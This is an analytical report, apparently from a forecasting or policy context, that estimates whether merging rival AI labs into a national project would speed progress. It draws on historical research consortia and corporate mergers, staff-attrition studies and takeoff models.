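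The study could not establish that they did learn as much. Its estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful. Companies also chose whether to join, and non-members' research spending rose from 7.4% to 11.3% of sales over the same period, for reasons the adjustments may not fully capture. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review, called the effect small and only marginally significant. When Irwin and Klenow asked the members directly, five replied. Three reported no change in total research spending, and two said greater efficiency had let them spend less.

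Members also disagreed about what to research. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from advanced manufacturing processes to grants for equipment makers. In a 1991 survey by the General Accounting Office, a government auditor, several executives of member companies said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through personal contact. This suggests that a merged AI project would need the rival labs' researchers as well as their files.

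If a merger saved AI labs 9% of their research compute without losing any results, each remaining unit of compute would produce about 1.1 times as much research. The saving could be larger, because SEMATECH pooled only a small part of its members' research. Even so, it would come from the labs' combined research, and M would already include it.

### Japan's VLSI project

SEMATECH's founders were responding to Japan's chip industry, which had itself benefited from a research consortium. In the mid-1970s the Japanese government brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi and Toshiba to develop very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), chips with far more components than earlier ones. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan puts the investment at 110 billion yen.

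Researchers from the five companies and a government laboratory worked together in one laboratory (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*). Much of the shared work concerned techniques for making very small circuit patterns, such as drawing them with electron beams. Tarui (1979) reviewed this field in *LSI and VLSI research in Japan* for the association that ran the project. The companies still competed with one another in developing and selling their own chips.

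By the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in memory chips. The Computer History Museum's *1978* attributes this lead to the project and the commercial work that followed it. But interviews with key figures at NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, reported in *Interfirm Cooperation in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s* (2013), suggest that developing chips jointly with customers, such as calculator makers, also contributed greatly to the companies' strength.

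Later imitations also make it harder to credit the consortium. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) reports that Japan launched many projects modelled on the VLSI project when its chip industry slumped in the 1990s. Japanese chip makers kept losing market share. The original project may have worked because the companies all needed the same basic manufacturing techniques at the same time. Rival AI labs also have some needs in common, such as software that keeps large training runs going when chips fail, but they may find it harder to agree on which model designs to pursue.

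### The case for duplication

Some duplicated research is useful. A training method may work only because of a peculiarity in one lab's data or code, and another lab that tries it independently is likely to discover this. Results vary widely even within one company. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for company and release date, models near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom. They suggest that specialisation and the uncertainty of training both contribute.

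Independent labs also try different approaches. If four labs each take a different approach to a problem, and each has an independent 30% chance of solving it, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A merged project that pursued only one approach would have to raise that approach's chance from 30% to 76% to do as well. The advantage of separate labs is smaller if all four rely on the same mistaken assumption.

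A single project can choose to keep several approaches going. On 23 May 1942, the committee in charge of the American uranium programme considered four ways of making bomb material. Gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation would extract the rare uranium-235 from natural uranium, and a nuclear reactor would produce plutonium. The committee could not tell which would work best, so it recommended pursuing all four, according to the Nuclear Museum.

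This was expensive, but time mattered more than money, as Chapter IX of Henry Smyth's 1945 official report, *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*, explains. It was also a sensible precaution. According to the Nuclear Museum, the project never produced a workable centrifuge, and the Army dropped its support for that method in January 1944. Because work on the other methods had continued, the failure did not stop the project.

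The committee's list still missed one useful method, liquid thermal diffusion. Philip Abelson was working on it at the Naval Research Laboratory and had lost contact with the main programme by 1942, according to *MORE URANIUM RESEARCH*, a government history page. The Manhattan Project later used his method to make slightly enriched uranium for its other plants. If the central programme had absorbed all uranium research in 1942 and closed the less promising work, it might have lost this method.

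Keeping several approaches open would be harder for a project with a fixed stock of chips. The wartime committee had plenty of money, but the merged project in the example has only 50 units. Two equal programmes would get 25 each, just 1.25 times what the leader had alone, and four would get 12.5 each, less than the leader started with. The project could test most ideas in small experiments and reserve large runs for the best ones. This would save a lot of compute, but the project might reject the methods Davidson describes, whose value is apparent only at large scale.

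## What mergers of research organisations have cost

The estimates of M assume that people in the merged project work as well as people in the leading lab did. A commenter on Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) challenged this assumption. The commenter argued that an AI project's pace depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which research to drop and how to debug a training run, so a badly run organisation with ten times the budget could progress more slowly than a good one. The commenter also argued that a single project would probably have worse management than the best of several competing labs.

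The authors accepted that a merger might not speed up development. Their note had already listed bureaucracy and reduced innovation as possible drawbacks, and had left open whether extra compute would outweigh them. One author tentatively agreed that full consolidation was more likely to slow progress, but had not thought deeply about how much compute a central project would gain, and might change their mind if the gain were large.

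If research output rises in proportion to compute, a project with ten times the leader's compute produces more research than the leader as long as it gets more than a tenth as much from each unit of compute. With AI 2027's estimate of M, which is 2.5, it has to get more than 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. In practice, doubling the compute probably produces less than twice the research, which raises that threshold. A merger of AI labs therefore leaves much less room for bad management than the commenter's tenfold budget does.

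### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google merged its two main AI labs in April 2023. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Brain, a team within Google Research, would join DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, became Google's chief scientist and took charge of its most important technical projects, starting with the models that became Gemini. The rest of Google Research was not part of the merger.

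The merger ended duplicated work, as a national project would. Google Research and DeepMind had been training separate large language models, PaLM at Google Research and Gopher and Chinchilla at DeepMind. Dean said in July 2024 that Google could now "pool the compute" for one large effort instead of several fragmented ones (Goldman 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). Google has not published how much compute each lab had. If they had equal amounts, the merger doubled the compute available to a single effort (M = 2), a gain that fourfold annual growth would produce in six months.

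Google also had a much easier task than a government would. Both labs already had the same owner and used the same company's chips and data centres. Hassabis (2023) told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the labs' leaders had spent months coordinating their work before the announcement.

Even so, the labs worked very differently. The Verge's *Inside Google's AI culture clash* reported that Brain let researchers follow their own interests and publish freely. At DeepMind, Hassabis assembled teams for specific problems, and researchers complained about the layers of approval they needed before submitting a paper. The timing of the merger announcement shocked employees at both labs, some of whom had expected it months later. Brian Kihoon Lee, a senior Brain researcher whom Google had recently laid off, predicted that both labs would lose, as projects were cancelled and people left.

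Google released PaLM 2 three weeks after announcing the merger, but the work on that model predated the merger. The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, nearly eight months after the announcement. AI Productivity describes the reviews as ranging from underwhelming to "not better than GPT-4", a model OpenAI had released nine months earlier. Any lab needs months to build a new generation of models, so not all of those eight months count as delay.

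The reorganisation went on for much longer. In April 2024 Google moved the remaining teams that built AI models from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Researchers on responsible AI moved too, a transfer that Google's *Building for our AI future* explains. The Gemini app team followed that October, according to Slashdot's *Google Shifts Gemini App Team To DeepMind*, and the AI Studio developers moved later. Bloomberg interviewed about two dozen Google employees in mid-2024. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, guidelines imposed from above frustrated some researchers, and two people described growing fatigue.

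### Success and trouble after the merger

Google took the lead 31 months after the merger. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red". In an interview the following April, Hassabis gave the merger some of the credit, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). He said the merger had brought DeepMind computing infrastructure it had lacked, and that the lab had gone back to working like a startup.

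But many other things changed in those 31 months. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its capital spending to $91.4 billion in 2025, and Google kept improving its own chips. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google also paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), and part of his team. Shazeer then co-led Gemini. Two separate labs with the same money, chips and people might have done as well, but there is no comparison case to test this.

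The lead was also brief. In 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had neglected coding, and one said constant 60-hour weeks were burning people out. In June, Shazeer left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that in August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and Dean left with three colleagues to found a company. Google did not link these changes to the delays. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis said that Hassabis's new role would let him concentrate on AGI and science.

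This episode gives the management objection some support. At the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic, yet by August 2026 Google's strongest released model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis blamed departures and poor allocation of compute, and concluded that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. That conclusion was premature, because by October Google's best public model was less than three months behind the leaders. If bad management caused the slump, it delayed Google's progress by months.

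It is hard to blame the merger for problems that appeared three years later. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly because rivals were offering large sums of money and shares in companies about to go public. Those offers would also have tempted them if the labs had stayed separate.

### xAI and SpaceX

SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows how much disruption can follow a merger that adds no compute. The deal closed on 2 February 2026 and valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX had no rival lab with chips to contribute, so M was 1.

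Elon Musk's remaining co-founders at xAI had all left within eight weeks of the deal. He had started the company with 11. Five left before the deal and four more had gone by the middle of March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026), and the last two reportedly followed by the end of the month. These last six included the heads of pre-training and reasoning, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). xAI reportedly paused Macrohard, its most ambitious project, when the project's leader left a few weeks after taking over.

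Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and said that xAI had to be "rebuilt from the foundations up". Many of its problems predated the merger. About a dozen senior engineers had already left, and Musk admitted in March that xAI's coding tools could not compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The six departures out of six are therefore weak evidence of how a merger affects a healthy lab. In the filing for its stock market listing, SpaceX nonetheless warns investors that integrating acquired businesses is "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming", as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports.

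A second deal went more smoothly at first. In April SpaceX's AI unit formed a partnership with Cursor, which makes coding tools. In July they released Grok 4.5, the first model they had trained together (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after releasing Grok 4.6. Cursor (2026) expected the deal to provide the compute for stronger models. The companies' strengths were complementary, since SpaceX had the chips and Cursor had engineers who knew what programmers wanted. Rival labs overlap far more, so merging them creates more disputes over whose model and managers to keep.

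Despite the new releases, Musk told Cursor's staff on the day the purchase closed that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

### Who leaves after an acquisition

Famous departures don't show how many ordinary employees leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US Census Bureau records to follow workers at 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011. The final sample had 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same years.

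New employees often leave soon after they arrive, so Kim matched each acquired worker with ordinary hires at the same company who were similar in age, gender and previous earnings. In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the matched hires. The difference shrank in later years, probably because the people who disliked their new employer had already gone.

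Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer. To test this, Kim scored each company by how often its former employees had moved on to startups. Acquired workers whose old company scored higher than the buyer were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. The same mismatch made no significant difference among ordinary hires. High earners were also more likely to leave than low earners, which matters for a lab that depends on a few exceptional people.

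The 34% figure understates the total loss because Kim left out people who never spent two quarters with the new owner, about 10% of the acquired workers. Out of 100 acquired workers, about 10 would therefore leave almost at once and 31 (34% of the other 90) would leave in the following year, for a total of about 41. The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals. Some of the 41 would also have left if the startup had stayed independent, so the loss due to the acquisition is smaller. The 22-point gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires is a better estimate of that loss, though still a rough one.

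Buyers can reduce these losses. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, reports that the gap was smaller when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. A national project could likewise keep the labs' teams separate and put only their chips under common control. It would then lose fewer people, but the teams would also learn less from each other's unpublished methods.

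AI researchers differ from the workers in Kim's sample in ways that could push the figure up or down. In 2026 they could choose among several rich employers, but after a merger of every leading American lab they would have few places to go. They could still found companies. *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (Kim, 2020) reports that acquired workers often do. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded one earlier in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion (Fortune, 2026). But if the government had directed most large clusters to the national project, a new company would struggle to get enough compute for frontier research.

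State control would give some researchers a further reason to leave. After Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, more than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal, and London staff began trying to form a union. A national project would have much closer ties to the military than a supplier does. Others might leave because they could not get a security clearance or did not want to move to a secure site. Patriotism and the chance to work on the country's most advanced AI could keep some people in, but it is impossible to predict from commercial acquisitions how many would stay.

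### Research output after drug company mergers

Large drug companies have merged often enough for economists to compare them statistically, but the comparison can mislead because companies often merge when their patents are about to expire and they have few new drugs coming. Their research might have declined even if they had stayed independent.

In *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (2007), Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson estimated how likely each company was to merge, given its finances, expiring patents and new products. They then compared companies that merged with companies that had been about as likely to merge but did not. Companies that were likely to merge increased their R&D more slowly whether or not they merged. In that comparison, R&D spending changed about as much at large companies that merged as at similar ones that stayed independent. Small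 companies that merged did worse, perhaps because integration took money away from research.

Spending is only an input to research, but *Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) looked at research performance. It found that merged companies did worse on average than comparable companies that had not merged. Mergers between companies with similar technologies did no better than other mergers, although similar research programmes should be the easiest to combine.

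Neither result transfers directly to AI. Drug companies often merge to cut costs, partly by closing laboratories, whereas a national project would aim to do more research with the same resources. Drug research also benefits much less from concentrating equipment than AI training does. Still, the studies give no reason to expect that size alone makes a research organisation better. They also show why xAI's troubles are weak evidence against mergers, since SpaceX bought a lab that was already struggling, while a national project would include the most successful lab in the country.

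### Mergers that governments arranged

The British government tried something closer to a national project in 1959 and 1960, when it used its defence orders to push the country's aircraft makers into a few large groups. Vickers, English Electric and Bristol formed the British Aircraft Corporation, and Hawker Siddeley took over de Havilland and several smaller companies.

The first major test was the TSR-2, a strike aircraft that Vickers and English Electric had to design together. Their design teams were more than 300 kilometres apart and worked differently. The aircraft first flew in September 1964, behind schedule and far over budget, and a new government cancelled it the following April. The merger was only one of the causes. The air force had also asked for an extremely demanding aircraft, and the engines had problems. The merged groups later built some very good aircraft, including the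 Harrier jump jet. But British manufacturers kept losing ground to American ones, and in 1977 the state nationalised both groups and merged them into one.

Britain's computer makers had a similar experience after 1968, when the government helped finance a merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL) as a national competitor to IBM. ICL inherited two incompatible ranges of computers and chose to develop a third, which reached the market in 1974. The government had to guarantee ICL's loans in 1981, and Japan's Fujitsu bought control in 1990. Given IBM's size, the separate companies might have failed sooner. A merged AI project could avoid at least the delay of developing a new system by adopting the leading lab's models and methods at once. But the other labs' engineers, whom the project needs to run those labs' chips, would then have to give up their own work.

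SEMATECH avoided most of these problems because its members stayed separate companies.

### How long a delay the compute gain can cover

None of these cases directly measures the delay from a merger, so any range is a judgement. Two months of lost progress seems a reasonable low figure, for a project that keeps the labs' teams and leaders in place and mainly reassigns chips. The high figure could be twelve months, for a full merger in which managers fight over which model to develop and many senior people leave. About six months seems most likely for a full merger. Google took eight months to release its first joint models and would have needed some of that time anyway, but merging rival companies is harder than merging two labs with one owner.

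These figures measure lost progress in months, and the slowdown can last longer. For example, a project that works at half speed for a year loses six months of progress.

Between 10% and 40% of the rivals' staff might plausibly leave in the first year because of the merger, with a middle value of about 20%, close to Kim's gap of 22 points. Even the high figure would leave the project with enough people. If the leader had 1,000 researchers and the rivals 1,500, losing 40% of the rivals' staff would still leave 1,900. The main danger is that those who leave include the few who know how to run the largest training jobs or get the most out of an unfamiliar chip.

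A delay cancels the gain when it is as long as the gain's time equivalent, about eight months for M = 2.5 at fourfold annual growth. If the merger delays every later milestone by that much, the project reaches each one when the independent leader would have. The table shows the gain minus each of the three delays for several values of M. The value 2.05 assumes 70% efficiency for the rivals' chips, and 3.5 is the value for the five American labs.

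| M | Time equivalent at 4× a year | Net gain after a 2-month delay | After a 6-month delay | After a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 5 months | 3 months | −1 month | −7 months |
| 2.05 | 6 months | 4 months | 0 | −6 months |
| 2.5 | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months | −4 months |
| 3.5 | 11 months | 9 months | 5 months | −1 month |

A merger can make up for a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. If compute grows 2.25-fold a year, a merger with M = 2.5 can make up for a delay of about 14 months.

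The subtraction assumes that the project never makes up for lost time, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose it does no research for six months, then restarts with 2.5 times the compute the leader would have had. By eight and a half months after the merger, it has used as much research compute in total as the leader would have used by then, and it is ahead from that point on. If progress depends mainly on the total compute used for experiments, the project can eventually make up for even a serious delay. It makes up less of the delay if progress depends on long chains of experiments that must run one after another.

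Permanently bad management does more damage. If the project gets only 60% as much from each unit of compute as the leader did, M falls from 2.5 to 1.5. An M of 1.5 is worth three and a half months, and the project does not recover the rest of the gain over time.

A government can also limit the risk by changing the leading lab as little as possible. It could leave the lab's researchers and managers alone and give them the rivals' chips as engineers get the chips ready. If the rivals' staff then quit or take a year to settle in, the project gains less compute than planned, but the original team keeps working. This approach is closer to the merger in AI 2027 than to Google's. It would be politically harder because rival executives would have to accept a junior role from the start.

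### When AI does much of the research

AI that can do research would remove some of these problems. A copy of the leader's best model could run on the rivals' chips as soon as the software was ready, with no need to recruit or persuade it. AI agents could also read the rivals' code and experiment records, translate programs, and answer questions that would otherwise go to the people who wrote the code or ran the experiments. Losing 20% of the rivals' engineers would then matter much less than it would today.

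The loss of a few senior people could matter more. Axios wrote in June 2026 that labs placed extraordinary value on the few people who knew how to direct research, even as they raced to automate it. These people attract other good researchers and choose which ideas to pursue. If each directs thousands of AI agents, a bad replacement can waste a large part of the project's compute.

Faster research also makes every week of delay more expensive. A 2.5-fold gain is worth a little under five months when effective compute grows tenfold a year. If AI researchers raised that rate to a hundredfold a year, it would equal:

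ln 2.5 ÷ ln 100 = 0.2 years, or about 10 weeks

A six-month disruption would have to shrink to less than ten weeks for the merger to break even on the same terms. AI could plausibly shorten the technical work by that much. It would do less to speed up contract negotiations, security clearances or executives' disputes over who is in charge, unless the people involved let AI settle these too.

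## How takeoff models turn a one-time jump into faster progress

A merger adds compute all at once, but researchers need months or years to turn it into better AI. Several groups have built mathematical models of this process, mainly to estimate when AI could do all AI research and how fast it would improve afterwards. Some can represent a merger if the user changes one input. Others can't because they treat the whole world as a single developer.

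### Which models contain separate projects

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, written in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, simulates the world's spending on software research, hardware research and training runs. It assumes that everyone has the same level of software. Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second kind of AI takes 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. A 2.5-fold gain covers about a tenth of that gap on a logarithmic scale (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 10,000).

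To represent a merger, a user would raise the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run. This would not speed up research in the model, because the model already pools all the world's research. In the fastest takeoffs, developers quickly devote more of the world's chips to training, so these simulations already include something like a merger.

Epoch AI's GATE (2025) also models the world as one economy, in which a single decision-maker divides output between consumption, chips and research. No rival labs compete for the chips, so GATE assumes that consolidation is already complete. To simulate a merger, a user could cut training compute to one lab's share, such as the 11% of running chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and raise it on the merger date.

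The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes one leading project with its own staff and compute. The project first develops an Automated Coder, which replaces its entire coding staff. It must then develop a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human's "research taste" (skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them). After that, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs out of compute. A merger is easy to represent in this model as a jump in the project's compute on a chosen date, with a matching jump in staff if the rivals' researchers join too.

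The model uses a fixed projection of compute growth, regardless of AI progress. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant with the same assumption, in which compute grows about 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a merger that raises compute 2.5-fold provides the same gain as nearly 11 months of hardware growth.

The 2026 updates kept the single project. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up the labs' software engineers, and the other extrapolates revenue. Revenue would be a poor guide after a merger, because a national project might cut off paying customers just as its models improved.

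In AI 2040, which includes its own takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Project recommends a slowdown in which all AI research is public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. A merger in that world could gather chips for larger training runs but would add little to research, since every company could already use every result. The group also uses its modelling to assess secret projects, which it expects to have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the slowdown. The same modelling could be applied to a merger by multiplying one project's compute instead of dividing it.

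| Model | Developer it represents | Input to change for a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | The whole world | Share of world compute in the largest training run |
| GATE | The whole world | Training compute, after cutting it to one lab's share |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 and 2026 | One leading project | The project's compute and staff |
| AI 2040 takeoff forecast | Many companies with public research, or one secret project | One developer's compute |

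### Research after a jump in compute

A single equation shows most of what a merger does to research. Economists use it for technologies in which new ideas get harder to find, and both of the world models contain a version of it:

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the quality of software, measured by how much useful training a lab gets from each operation. R is research input, the combined work of researchers and experiments, and k is a scaling constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research runs in parallel. Doubling the input doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because teams repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder each improvement becomes as software gets better.

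If a merger multiplies R by M, the growth rate of software immediately rises by a factor of M^λ. With M = 2.5 and λ = 0.5, software progress is initially about 1.6 times as fast as before. AI may already give Anthropic a similar boost. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's November assessment that AI makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast.

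The boost from a merger fades because the project uses up the easier ideas sooner. Research returns to its old speed once the added difficulty cancels the added input. If G is the factor by which software is then ahead, this happens when G^β = M^λ, which gives:

G = M^(λ/β)

Nobody can measure λ and β directly, but their ratio λ/β, which Davidson calls r, is easier to estimate. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If software efficiency improves sixfold a year while research input grows fourfold, r is ln 6 ÷ ln 4, or 1.29. The merged project's software then ends up about 3.3 times (2.5^1.29) as efficient as the leader's would have been without the merger.

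### Three and a half months that grow to eight

At these rates, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 6 = 24 a year. The time equivalent of M = 2.5 is:

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 24 = 0.92 ÷ 3.18 = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months

An M of 4.5 is worth 5.7 months. Against hardware alone the same two values were worth 8 and 13 months.

But three and a half months is only the gain on the day of the merger. After that, faster research produces better software, and the project's lead keeps growing. Solving the equation for M = 2.5, λ = 0.5 and the growth rates above gives the following path.

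| Time since the merger | Speed of research, compared with no merger | Quality of software, compared with no merger | Time saved in effective compute | Time saved in software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.0 | 3.5 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 1.35 | 1.5 | 5.0 months | 2.7 months |
| 1 year | 1.23 | 1.9 | 5.9 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 years | 1.10 | 2.5 | 7.0 months | 6.3 months |
| 4 years | 1.02 | 3.1 | 7.7 months | 7.5 months |
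| Eventually | 1.00 | 3.3 | 7.9 months | 7.9 months |

The lead gradually approaches eight months, as in the hardware calculation, because the merger gives the project the hardware it would otherwise have had eight months later, and its software slowly catches up with that hardware. A different λ changes how long this takes but not the final lead, provided ordinary growth stays the same. If λ is 0.3, for example, research is initially only 1.3 times as fast, and the boost takes longer to fade.

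Few takeoff forecasts include four more years of steady growth, so the rows for the first year or two matter most. In those rows, the gain is about four to seven months, before subtracting any losses from integration.

### Checking the growth rates

The fourfold rate for hardware fits the leading labs' growth in 2025 and the forecasts for 2026. At ronbodkin's 2.8-fold rate, the immediate gain in effective compute would be 3.9 months instead of 3.5.

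The sixfold rate for algorithms is less certain. It comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 how fast the capabilities of the best models were rising and how much compute their developers had used to train them. Epoch then used a statistical analysis to divide the improvement between larger training runs and better software.

Kaplan's statement of December 2026 suggests that software accounts for a larger share of progress. Kaplan credited algorithms with most of the recent progress and wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, their estimates of compute growth would still be correct. If they overestimated recent models by more, they attributed gains to larger training runs that actually came from algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows 18-fold a year. An analyst who thinks that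 training runs tripled in size would attribute a factor of 6 to software, but if the runs only doubled, the correct factor is 9.

Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning and do not appear in measures of pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, or prediction error, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its lower pre-training loss.

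Pre-training progress has sped up too. Cotra and Denain put the turning point for OpenAI's models in February 2026, when their error measure began falling by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. The companies' capability scores accelerated much less, and researchers disagree about why. A forum commenter replying to backslashN guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 multiplied effective compute by about three.

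Broader measures also point to faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains in efficiency.

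The next table shows how the immediate gain shrinks as algorithms improve faster, with hardware growing fourfold a year in every row. In the last row, algorithms improve twice as fast as in the sixfold estimate, which is 6 × 6 = 36-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | M = 2.5 | M = 3.5 | M = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold (Aschenbrenner in 2024) | 4.3 months | 5.9 months | 7.1 months |
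| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months | 4.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold (rumours that Davidson mentions) | 3.0 months | 4.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 36-fold | 2.2 months | 3.0 months | 3.6 months |

The sixfold rate is probably too low for late 2026, and three months may be a better estimate for M = 2.5. Compute is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs discover better algorithms by running experiments. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of this research, even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

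If labs do keep their training runs small, a merger would not raise effective compute on the first day. Its benefit would come entirely from research, as in the table's software-only figures. At the sixfold rate, the project would be 4.4 months ahead after a year.

If a merged project enlarged its training runs, it would gain a little extra from methods that work better at larger scale. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a lab's 2026 algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms in a run of 1e25 FLOP, but 3.3 times as efficient in a run three times that size. Published rates of algorithmic progress already include such gains, because training runs grew over the period in which researchers measured those rates. A merger would provide a one-time gain of this kind earlier than it would otherwise have come.

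### When the chips come without the people

The equation treats research input as one quantity, so multiplying it by M assumes that staff increase along with compute. If many researchers leave, the result depends on whether extra experiments can replace them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), between compute and labour. It measures how readily labs use more compute and less labour when compute becomes relatively cheaper. A σ above 1 means compute and labour can largely replace each other. A σ of zero means a lab needs them in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs buses and drivers.

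Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite answers. Counting all research compute gave a σ of about 2.6. Dividing research compute by the size of a frontier training run, to estimate how many large experiments a lab could run, gave a σ close to zero. The data cover only four companies over a decade, which is too little to show which answer is right.

Both cases fit a standard formula in which labour and compute have equal weight:

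R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L and C are the merged project's staff and compute as multiples of what the leader had before the merger. As σ approaches zero, R approaches the smaller of the two. The table uses a C of 2.5 and a λ of 0.5. The leader has 1,000 researchers and its rivals have 1,500, as in the earlier example of staff losses.

| Staff of the merged project | L | Initial speed of research if σ is 2.6 | Initial speed if σ is near zero |
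|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 20% of rivals' staff leave | 2.2 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 40% of rivals' staff leave | 1.9 | 1.48 | 1.38 |
| No rival staff join | 1.0 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| No rival staff join and a fifth of the leader's staff leave | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.89 |

Moderate staff losses do little harm under either estimate, but the difference between the estimates matters if the project gets the rivals' chips and few of their people. If σ is near zero, giving those chips to an otherwise unchanged leading lab would not speed up its research. The lab could use them only for larger training runs or for serving customers.

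That pessimistic result assumes the leader had just enough compute for its researchers beforehand. If its researchers were already waiting for chips, more chips would help even without more people. Kaplan's comment about compute suggests that researchers at Anthropic are often waiting for chips.

Under the low estimate of σ, the project must also choose between larger models and faster research. If it makes its frontier training run 2.5 times as large and has 2.5 times the research compute, it can do the same number of frontier-scale experiments as before.

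### When AI does the research

Once AI can do all the research, compute supplies both the researchers and the experiments. A project with 2.5 times the chips can run 2.5 times as many AI researchers and give each one as much compute for experiments as before. The ratio of researchers to experimental compute stays the same, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other.

Software now also feeds back into research. If a lab halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, it can run twice as many on the same chips. In the simplest case R equals C × S, where C is the project's compute, and the equation becomes:

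growth rate of S = k × C^λ × S^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Davidson's illustration of this case, which holds hardware fixed, shows software rising steeply five to eight months after AI takes over the research. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

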